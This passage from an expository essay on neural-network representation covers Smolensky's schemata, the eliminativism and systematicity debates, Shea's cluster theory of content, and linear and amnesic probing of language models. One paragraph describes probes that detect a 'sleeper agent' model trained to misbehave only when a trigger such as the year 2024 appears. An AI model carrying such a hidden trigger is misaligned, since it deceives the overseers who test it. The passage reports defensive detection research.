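| Brown powder touching metal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red berries on a branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
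| Contains caffeine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any of the three columns could be called the "coffee" vector. Their average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1). Adding it to "cup without coffee" produces a cup with a hint of berries and only a third of the heat, which matches no real coffee. The three columns share only caffeine, which tea also contains. A single "coffee" vector therefore summarizes the contexts used to make it. If the examples came from cafés and kitchens, it will work well there but may work badly for plantations.

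The coffee vectors have a family resemblance, and the features they share can produce shared effects on later processing, so Smolensky did not conclude that there is no representation of coffee. In a conventional program, the symbol "coffee" is identical in every phrase and only the symbols around it change, whereas in a distributed network the context also changes the pattern itself. The table exaggerates how much the pattern changes because it uses so few features. The amount of variation in a real network has to be measured.

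### "Merely metaphorical" schemata

Smolensky applied the same reasoning to the 1986 room network. The network behaves as though it had a bathroom schema, since removing the bathtub from the network's default bathroom distinctly lowers goodness, but no such schema appears in its equations. He called schemata informal, approximate descriptions and added that "one might even say they are merely metaphorical", but he thought they help people understand a complicated system.

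That phrase is stronger than his argument supports. Elsewhere in the paper he identifies schemata with the shapes of the peaks, and the weights determine those shapes exactly, so a bathroom peak is a real feature of the network. The description becomes approximate when someone summarises the peak in a few words, such as "a very small room with a bathtub", and uses the summary to predict where the network will settle.

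An approximate description can still be useful. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who commented on the paper, gave the example of the rule that a thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops below a set point. The switch may bounce for a few milliseconds as it closes, which the rule does not predict, but nobody would abandon the rule over that. Touretzky thought connectionists had yet to show that conceptual descriptions of language fail in more important ways. Smolensky replied that one should derive both the rule and the conditions in which it fails, such as rapid swings in temperature, from the mechanics of the switch. He had done something like this for the circuit model, but nobody had done it for room schemata, so no one could predict how misleading they would be for an unusual combination of clues.

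### Caloric or planets

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, one of the 1988 commentaries, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that Smolensky had understated the consequences of his own view. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false, however useful it may be. By the same reasoning, if Smolensky is right, theories at the conceptual level are false, and the symbols they describe may not exist. Stich compared these symbols to caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier and other scientists once thought was responsible for heat. Caloric theory gave good explanations and increasingly accurate predictions, but once physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, they concluded that the fluid did not exist.

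Stich knew that a false theory can describe real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that they don't exist. Stich had no general test for when a theory is so wrong that the things it describes don't exist, and called it a judgment call. He thought mental symbols were more like caloric, which doesn't exist, than like planets. A conventional model can add a symbol for echidnas to its memory, whereas a network learns about echidnas through small changes to weights all over the network. Usually no identifiable group of units comes to refer to echidnas.

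Smolensky answered that the history of heat supports his side. Caloric disappeared, but thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, survived, and the theory of molecular motion explained why it works. He proposed the general principle that if a detailed theory implies that a coarser theory's laws hold approximately in certain conditions, then the coarser theory gives genuine, though approximate, explanations there.

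Both sides have a point, because "kitchen schema" can mean two things. If it means a stored record with slots for a sink and an oven, as in Minsky's frames, the room network has none, and Stich's comparison with caloric is fair. If it means whatever makes the network add a sink and a refrigerator when given an oven, the network has one in its weights. In that case the older theories were wrong about the schema's form, which is closer to the case of the planets.

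Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made a similar argument about beliefs. They started from the everyday assumption that beliefs are separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says he stayed at the hotel and returned on the train. Clouseau infers that the butler is lying, and people assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

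To show what would be missing in a network, they trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". It also gave the right answer to "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many weights throughout the two networks differed, and they could find no part of the second that held the extra fact. They also could not make sense of asking whether a network's knowledge that dogs have fur had played a part in its answer about cats' legs.

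They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. They also considered whether a belief is the pattern over the hidden units when the network processes a statement, but rejected this because people keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them, while a network has only one overall pattern at a time. This objection counts against a kitchen pattern stored between runs, which the designers of the room network had already denied, but it does not rule out a pattern that represents a kitchen while the network processes one.

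The argument's weakest step is concluding that there are no separate parts because none have been found. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the networks might encode each statement separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find such an encoding. That was reasonable in 1990, but it makes the argument depend on how thoroughly researchers have searched.

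### Constituents that do causal work

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also published in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected from the opposite direction, arguing that mental symbols exist and that connectionism couldn't account for them. On their view, thoughts have parts that combine as words do in a sentence, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts use the same parts in different positions.

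A network that simply turns on its units for a lamp and a desk cannot distinguish a lamp on a desk from a desk on a lamp, since both produce the same pattern. The coffee example raises a related problem. If the pattern for coffee is different in every context, it is unclear what lets a network treat the coffee in a cup and the coffee in a can as the same thing.

Philosophers often put the challenge as a dilemma, as McLaughlin does in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionists can't explain why abilities to think related thoughts occur together, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a system of symbols out of units, they have only described how a brain might implement the symbolic theory, not offered an alternative to it. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine likewise argued in their commentary on Smolensky that if the parts of a pattern help to explain what the network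 does, the network implements symbols, and if they don't, their presence is an accident.

Smolensky replied that parts can help to explain behaviour without being exact. The features that all the coffee patterns share cause much of the similarity in the patterns' effects, which is roughly what the identical symbol does in a program. He also developed a method for representing structure, the tensor product, which multiplies the pattern for each item by a pattern for its role and adds the results.

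Suppose the lamp's pattern is (1, 2) and the desk's is (3, 1). The first half of the combined pattern is the item on top plus the item underneath, and the second half is the item on top minus the item underneath. A lamp on a desk is then (4, 3, −2, 1), and a desk on a lamp is (4, 3, 2, −1). The two combined patterns differ, though neither contains (1, 2) or (3, 1). Averaging the two halves recovers the item on top, which for the lamp on the desk is (1, 2).

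Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part isn't present just because it can be calculated from the whole, and that something absent can't cause anything. The best answer is that the next layer of the network can do the calculation. If its weights average the two halves, replacing the lamp with a vase changes what that layer receives just as replacing a symbol would. Researchers can test whether a network's later layers use a part in this way by changing the part. The dilemma therefore allows for parts that are causes without being symbols, but a connectionist who claims that a network has such parts needs to show their effects.

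### Patterns that compress

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests a different test for whether a high-level description picks out something real. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, even with some errors. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of on-off cells that follow a simple, exact rule. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without calculating any cells, although the prediction fails if the glider hits something.

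By this test, the five schemata of the room network are real patterns. Listing the final states of 1,000 runs with a single clue takes 40,000 bits, one for each unit in each run. Listing the five stable patterns once takes 200 bits, and recording which one occurred takes about 2.3 bits per run, for a total of about 2,500 bits.

The saving is smaller for unusual rooms. The large bedroom with a sofa differs from the default bedroom in at least six units, four for extra furniture and fittings and two for size. Naming one unit out of 40 takes about 5.3 bits, so describing the room as "bedroom, with six exceptions" takes about 34 bits, not much less than the 40 needed to list every unit. A schema can therefore be a real pattern across ordinary cases but give very little information about an unusual one.

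An eliminativist can object that this test is too easy to pass, since the theory of caloric also gave compact and accurate predictions. Dennett's view can accommodate this by separating the regularity from its explanation. Heat does flow from hot things to cold ones as the theory described, and that pattern is real even though caloric is not. Similarly, the room network's tendency to settle into a kitchen pattern is real even though the network stores no frame.

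The harder problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn is that a compressed description of a system's behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Two systems could produce the same pattern of behaviour, one by manipulating symbols and the other by looking up answers in an enormous table. Dennett accepted this because he thought people attribute beliefs based on patterns in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces them. But the mechanism matters to someone who wants to know how a network will behave after damage or retraining.

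Compression also doesn't determine what a pattern is about. A description that used the numbers one to five instead of the names of the five rooms would save exactly as many bits.

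## Clusters in activation space as bearers of content

A short description of a network's behaviour does not explain why its states would be about kitchens, or about anything. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), the philosopher Nicholas Shea tried to explain this for networks that learn to classify things. He argued that the bearer of content in a hidden layer is a cluster, a group of activation patterns that lie close together in activation space and apart from others. A state's content is what it represents, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. Shea set out the view again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

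Shea's main case is the feed-forward network, in which activity passes once from input to output. The patterns in each of its clusters are close together only because different inputs produced similar activity, so the clusters are not attractors like those of the room network.

### Against microfeatures

In most classifiers, each output unit stands for one thing, such as a speech sound, because the designers trained it to. Researchers often interpret hidden units the same way. They find the samples that activate a unit most strongly, work out what these have in common, and call that the unit's "microfeature". A whole pattern then means some combination of its active units' microfeatures. Smolensky's coffee example followed this scheme.

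Learned units rarely represent anything so simple. Unit B in the first section's example network responds to tables and desks, but less if there is also an oven, so its microfeature would be something like "a table or a desk, unless an oven outweighs it". Shea objected that such contents are unlike anything people ordinarily think, which encourages eliminativism. These contents also depend on every unit in the layer, so adding or removing one changes the content of every pattern. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different units, so they would share few contents even if they had learned the same task equally well.

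Shea's most telling objection concerns untrained networks. Even with random weights, each unit responds more to some samples than to others, so each has a microfeature, but he thought there was no reason at all to attribute content to such a network.

### How clusters form, and why distance matters

To find the clusters, a researcher trains the network until it classifies most of its samples correctly, then freezes the weights and presents the samples again. Each correctly classified sample gives one point in the hidden layer's activation space. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of points and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest.

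Distance matters because the next layer applies the same weights to every pattern. If **w** lists the weights into a later unit, and **x** and **y** are two hidden patterns, the difference between the net inputs they produce has an upper limit:

|**w** · **x** − **w** · **y**| ≤ ‖**w**‖ × ‖**x** − **y**‖

The last term is the distance between the patterns. With weights of 1 and −1, for instance, ‖**w**‖ is about 1.41, so patterns 0.1 apart can't produce net inputs that differ by more than about 0.14.

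Patterns that a network treats alike need not be close together. If a unit's two input weights are equal and opposite, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) both give a net input of zero, though they are 1.13 apart. Shea accepted that a network can treat distant patterns alike, but argued that only closeness guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights are. In a trained network, though, the weights are fixed, and their effect on the patterns is what matters. He therefore suggested that researchers redraw the boundaries of clusters according to how much each difference between patterns affects the next layer.

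### Four conditions for content

A trained network can often classify samples that it has never met. Shea noted that these new samples often produce activity in the clusters that the training samples formed. The rest of the network then treats them like familiar samples, which explains its output but not why the output is right. For that, he argued, the new samples must share something with the old ones that bears on the task. He proposed that a network's clusters have content if:

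1. the network correctly classifies some samples whose input codes differ from those in the training set;
2. these new samples fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples;
3. they do so because they share a property with those training samples;
4. that property is relevant to the task.

Shea claimed only that networks that meet these conditions should be described in terms of content, not that every network meets them. He argued that the input codes can't explain the network's success, because the new codes are different from the old. This step needs more support, because a new code can differ from an old one and still overlap with it heavily, and Hinton and colleagues had shown that overlap alone can produce generalisation. A researcher therefore has to check that the new samples fall where they do because of the shared property, and not just because their codes resemble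 the old ones.

The conditions also specify little about what later layers do with a cluster. Shea proposed testing this by subtracting a cluster's characteristic activity from every pattern that contains it. The network should then do no better than chance on samples from that cluster and perform about as well as before on others. If a cluster combines components for "hairy", "pet" and "docile", removing the "docile" component should make the network treat the cluster's samples like those it previously treated as merely hairy pets. Shea offered this as a prediction and reported no results. The test resembles interventions that researchers now perform on language models.

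### What a cluster represents

To assign content to a cluster, Shea looked for a property that all its training samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in the layer's other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to the properties that the outputs represent. If one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones, the first represents red and the second blue.

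"Red or green" is also true of everything in the red cluster and of nothing in the blue one. Shea excluded it because he allowed only natural properties, roughly those that can appear in scientific laws. He admitted that explaining which properties are natural is a general problem in philosophy, and that his theory relies on a solution from elsewhere. This matters for the property of being a kitchen, which has no obvious place in any scientific law.

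The content of a cluster is a complete claim about the current sample, such as "this is red". The network cannot apply "red" to anything else, so the content is not the concept of red, which a thinker could combine with other concepts to think about a red car in another town. Shea said explicitly that his theory does not cover conceptual representation, though he thought clusters could supply material for a system that has concepts.

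Because the training samples fix a cluster's content, that content can be false of a later sample. Suppose a network learns to pronounce text and has one cluster for vowels and another for consonants. If it is then given the "y" in "yurt", which is a consonant, and the resulting pattern falls in the vowel cluster, the hidden layer has misrepresented the letter. This error will usually lead to a wrong output, though another error later in the network could happen to correct it.

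The standard of correctness comes from outside the network. The designers decide what the outputs mean, and the hidden layer's content derives from that decision. Shea thought that natural selection or learning from reward might set the standard in animals.

### Vowels, nouns and tanks

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, is his leading example. Its output units stood for features of individual speech sounds, and its training data never labelled any sounds as vowels. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, who built it, grouped the patterns of hidden-unit activity with their nearest neighbours, then repeatedly grouped those groups until they had a tree. The tree divided mainly into vowels and consonants, with finer phonetic types below.

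The result is interesting because the main division matches a phonetic distinction that would help with the task, since knowing that a letter is a vowel narrows down how to pronounce it. The existence of a main division means little by itself, because this procedure produces a tree from any set of points, including random ones.

Jeff Elman's 1990 network learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. The words had arbitrary binary codes, so the codes for "boy" and "girl" were no more alike than those for "boy" and "eat". After training, the network's hidden-layer activity patterns still clustered into nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. These categories help with prediction, since words for people and words for objects tend to appear with different verbs.

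Thornton (1994) reconsidered what such analyses imply in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, given that Steven Finch and Nick Chater had derived linguistic categories from the statistics of text. If simple counts of neighbouring words give similar groups, the network's groups are not evidence of an especially sophisticated grasp of grammar. They could still have content by Shea's standard, because a network may represent a property that is easy to extract.

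Shea contrasted these successes with a well-known story about a network trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on the original photographs but failed badly on a new batch. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Shea took the story from a 1993 book by the philosopher Andy Clark. He attributed the work to the Stanford Research Institute but indicated that the researchers never published it. The story's origin is doubtful, so it is useful as an illustration but not as evidence.

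On Shea's conditions, the network in the story has no cluster that represents tanks, because it could not classify the new photographs. Suppose it had correctly classified extra photographs from the original two sessions. These would have fallen into the old clusters because they had the same light as the training photographs. But morning light has no causal connection with whether a scene contains a tank, so it fails the relevance test, and the conditions give no reason to say that the clusters represent light either.

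That is awkward, because the label "morning light" would have let the army see the fault. Shea himself attributed the failure to the network's sensitivity to the wrong property. If the designers had called the task "sort these photographs by time of day", the same weights and clusters would have qualified as representing light. His theory is therefore better suited to explaining why a network succeeds at its official task than to finding out what it does instead.

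### Comparing content between networks

If clusters carry content, two networks with different weights might represent the same things. This possibility was central to a long dispute over "state-space semantics", the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal that a pattern's meaning depends on its position in a space. In one of his illustrations, each dimension stands for an aspect of a face, such as nose width, and similar faces lie close together. He drew three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty.

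The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked Churchland what gives the dimensions their own meanings. If the answer is their position in some further space, the same question arises again. If it is their causal connections with features such as noses, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning directly from its causal connections with dogs, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain that meaning. They also asked how two people could share a concept if their spaces had different dimensions. One person may know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara, and the theory provided no way to determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

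In 1998 Churchland replied that a point gets its meaning from its position relative to other meaningful points and from its causal relations to the world. He relied on a method that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell presented in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and described more fully in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). The method compares the distances between activity patterns rather than the activity of individual units. In the following invented example, one network has two hidden units and another has three.

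| | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.1) |
| Pattern for yellow | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Pattern for blue | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) |
| Distance from red to yellow | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Distance from yellow to blue | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Distance from red to blue | 1.13 | 1.16 |

The patterns look unrelated, but the distances come in the same order in both networks, so the pair would score +1, the maximum. A completely reversed order would score −1.

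Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 samples from the Munsell Book of Color into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, one using 96 input units and another only 12, and varied the hidden layer from one unit to ten. Shea reports that every comparison between trained networks with at least three hidden units gave a high agreement score. Comparisons between the input layers did not, so the agreement did not simply come from the inputs.

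Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, responded that the method addresses whether networks with different numbers of units can be in similar states, not whether those states mean the same thing. They denied that it settled even the first question. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another uses these three dimensions and a fourth, how alive a thing is, and believes that rocks are livelier than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but it would be strange to conclude that they have the same concept of a rock.

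They also doubted that similarity of meaning could ever replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A theory on which "dead" means anything sufficiently similar to being dead would wrongly count the sentence as true.

Shea agreed that similarity of content makes no sense unless sameness is possible. In his theory, two clusters have the same content if his rule assigns them the same property, even if their layers have different numbers of units. He treated a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as strong evidence of shared content when two networks have learned the same task. But he did not think shared content required a high score, since clusters with the same contents could be arranged differently. A high score also does not show that there are any clusters, because evenly spread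 points can match just as well.

Shea's account answers the objection about numbers of units well, but it gives up much of Churchland's original idea. Positions in the space only identify which patterns belong together, and the properties of the samples determine what those patterns mean. Fodor and Lepore had argued that if connections with the world fix the meaning of the dimensions, they could fix the rest too.

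Later work suggests that agreement between networks depends on the task. Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to a wider range of networks. Those that classified colours developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. Networks that recognised faces could arrange the same faces differently, sometimes in ways that did not reflect intuitive similarity. Researchers have many competing measures of this kind, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes what it means for two systems to be alike as a more basic question that is still open. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that a related method, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks, can lead to false conclusions about how the systems work.

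### Clusters without training

Shea's theory implies that a network has no bearers of content before training, because it has no clusters yet. In a later paper, *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, he wrote that NETtalk had no relevant clusters at the start. But there was already evidence that clusters can appear in recurrent networks like Elman's without any learning.

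*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) describes clusters in a recurrent network that had not been trained. Other researchers had trained recurrent networks on the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating strings of letters, and attributed the resulting clusters to training. Kolen built a similar network with two hidden units and random weights. When he fed it every valid string of up to eight letters, its activity patterns formed clear clusters according to the most recent letters. An earlier diagram by the other researchers had also shown such clusters before training.

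The explanation is that each update normally shrinks the space. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with an activation *x* between 0 and 1, and that each letter changes it as follows:

T: *x* → 0.25*x*

P: *x* → 0.25*x* + 0.75

*x* is between 0 and 0.25 after a T and between 0.75 and 1 after a P, whatever came before. Within the lower range, it is at most 0.0625 if the letter before the T was also a T, and at least 0.1875 if it was a P. The untrained network therefore produces two clusters, each containing two smaller ones.

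In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the grammar's state, and so which letters may come next. Each cluster based on the last two letters therefore belongs to a single state, though several clusters can share one. This match can make the network appear to have discovered the grammar, but Kolen thought that training mostly adjusts how the output layer uses clusters that are already there. He accepted that cluster analysis might be justified for feed-forward networks, so his result doesn't directly undermine the NETtalk example.

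Shrinking alone doesn't fully explain Elman's word categories either. It would separate the patterns by the latest word, but because the word codes are arbitrary, it gives no obvious reason for all the nouns to end up together. Those broad groups are better evidence of learning than the Reber clusters are, but the natural check is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. Researchers now make similar comparisons for sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers.

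Kolen's untrained network does not meet Shea's conditions. With random output weights it can't predict the next letter, so there is no successful performance for its clusters to explain. But suppose someone trains only the output weights and keeps the hidden weights random. Kolen pointed out that suitable outputs can always be found once the clusters are separate. The network could then predict correctly on new strings. These would fall into the existing clusters because they end in the same letters as the training strings, and those letters are relevant to the task. All four conditions would hold, even though training had not changed the activations in the hidden layer.

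Shea could accept this. In the later paper he distinguished information, which even an untrained network's activity carries, from representation, which also depends on how the rest of the system uses that activity. On this view, the clusters gain content when the outputs start to use them. But then his thesis was wrong to say that the hidden layer acquires its clusters only through training, because the clusters were already there and the network learned to use them.

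What the clusters in this network would represent depends on how finely a researcher divides them. Strings ending in T and X leave the grammar in the same state as strings ending in S and X, but the two form separate groups in Kolen's diagram. If each group counts as a cluster, the grammar's state does not distinguish them, so by Shea's rule the first represents only that the last two letters were T and X. But the network's trained outputs would be the same for both groups, so a researcher might instead merge all the groups that share a state. The merged cluster would then represent that state, which its strings have in common and which sets them apart from the rest. The choice matters for a string that breaks the rules early on and then ends in T and X. The cluster's response to that string is correct if the cluster represents the letters, but a mistake if it represents a state of the grammar.

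## Probes: information that can be read from activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a text is about a kitchen, from a network's activation patterns. The researcher chooses the property in advance, whereas in cluster analysis the researcher first groups the patterns and then works out what each group has in common. The patterns need not form clusters for a probe to work, as long as some boundary separates the patterns for texts with the property from the patterns for texts without it.

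### Building a linear probe

To build a linear probe for kitchens, a researcher runs a few thousand texts through a model and records one activation pattern for each, usually from a single layer and token position. Someone labels each text 1 if it is about a kitchen and 0 if it isn't. The researcher then fits the probe to most of the labelled patterns and tests it on the rest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses the pattern at the last token of each statement, with 70 per cent of the statements for training and 30 per cent for testing. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

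A logistic probe computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here **h** is the activation pattern, **w** holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the text is about a kitchen. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The boundary, where the score is zero and p is 0.5, is a flat surface in activation space, and **w** is the direction perpendicular to it.

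To fit the weights, a program sums (y − p)**h** over all the training texts, where y is each text's label, and adds a multiple of the sum to **w**. The table shows one such step for the three-unit network from the first section, with all weights starting at zero and b kept at zero for simplicity.

| Text | Activation pattern | Label | p before | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven and table | (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
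| Oven only | (0.8, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Table and desk | (0, 1.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Oven and desk (held out) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) | – | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The step changes **w** to (0.85, −0.55, 0.2), which already puts the three training texts on the correct sides of the boundary. The probe narrowly classifies the held-out text as a kitchen. This is correct only if the text was labelled a kitchen, because accuracy measures only how well a probe reproduces the labels.

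### Reading an accuracy score

A probe has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context. They reasoned that a probe could predict these random tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

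| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. Its 97.3 per cent on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score.

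*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. A probe can memorise a tag for "ran" only if the activation pattern makes it clear that the word is "ran", so control accuracy also depends on the model. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is consistent with this. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first.

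The wording of the input can also reveal the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple descriptions of the text, such as which short sequences of letters and words it contains, and used their accuracy as a floor for judging probes. Other researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot model from Meta. The probes' accuracies were 0.94 to 0.98, and the text classifiers' were 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and contained deliberate clues to these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them.

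A successful probe thus shows that, for inputs like those in the dataset, a particular kind of classifier can recover the label from the activity at a given layer and position with a given accuracy. The claim has to specify the kind of classifier. A model computes its activity from the text, so the activity can't hold information about the text's subject that the text lacks, but the layers can put the text's information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A failed probe shows less, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

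For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can read information from a model's activity. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave badly only when its prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. One probe ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time, although the examples used to fit it did not include the trigger. A safety monitor only needs to detect such inputs, but explaining why the model misbehaves also requires knowing which information the model uses.

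### Directions that the model ignores

The direction that fits the labels best may be one that the model hardly uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how this happens with probes that predict a number. If the activity is measured along directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each direction is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between activity along that direction and the number to predict, v is the variance of the activity, n is the number of examples, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the second dominates the probe even though activity along it barely changes. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.249 and 0.099.

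The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, which encodes the birth years of well-known people. They copied the activity along the probe's direction from the model's run on one person into its run on another. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the first person's. The probe with no penalty fitted the birth years best, but copying along its direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as without copying. A penalised probe fitted less well, but copying along its direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained for its effect on the output.

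Part of the first probe's better fit was probably noise, since the researchers measured fit on the same 8,000 prompts they had used for training. But the same failure occurred in a small transformer where they could use every possible input, so there was no sampling noise. They also used the interventions to choose the size of the penalty, so a penalty alone doesn't guarantee that a probe will find a direction the model uses.

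### Removing the information

If a model uses some information, removing it should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea. To remove a probe's direction from a pattern, one subtracts the part of the pattern that lies along it:

**h**′ = **h** − [(**h** · **w**) / (**w** · **w**)] **w**

In the three-unit network, removing the direction A minus B changes the two oven patterns to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), and the desk pattern to (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). The original direction now gives zero for all three, but a new probe can still separate the oven texts from the desk text, because unit A is 0.5 or lower for the oven texts and 0.6 for the desk text. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe after each removal and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common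 label.

They applied this to BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from their context. When the words were left visible in the input, BERT predicted 94 per cent of them correctly. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
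| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property worsened predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about a percentage point, so the result also depends on the task.

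The first row shows the method's main weakness. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions from a layer of 768 units, and random removal did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. The paper then tested two more precise methods, one of which uses the difference between the average pattern for each label and the average for the rest. Both needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Word prediction fell to 79 or 87 per cent, depending on the method, while removing 41 random directions barely affected it. BERT appears to use the information, but most of the original drop came from other damage.

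Even a precise method can remove information that is only correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its later layers. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in performance, though the retrained layers may have learned to compensate for other damage.

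Many researchers delete only a single direction, which makes a small effect hard to interpret. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. After one deletion, a new probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by less than 5 per cent, as if the information were unnecessary. Repeated deletion reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4 per cent.

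In one run, however, the network still solved its task after 23 deletions had reduced a linear probe's accuracy to near chance. The network may have kept the information in a form that linear probes can't read, or its later layers may not have depended on it. If the deletions harm task performance much more than random deletions do, the model depends on something in the deleted directions. If performance drops only slightly, the result shows little unless new probes also fail, and even then it applies only to information that a linear probe could have read.

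### A direction for truth

Truth is hard to probe for because true statements have no subject or wording in common. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for it in Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To choose where to probe, they ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and copied in activity from the same sentence about Toronto. Copying the activity at the end of the statement pushed the model's output towards "TRUE", so they trained their probes on activity from that position.

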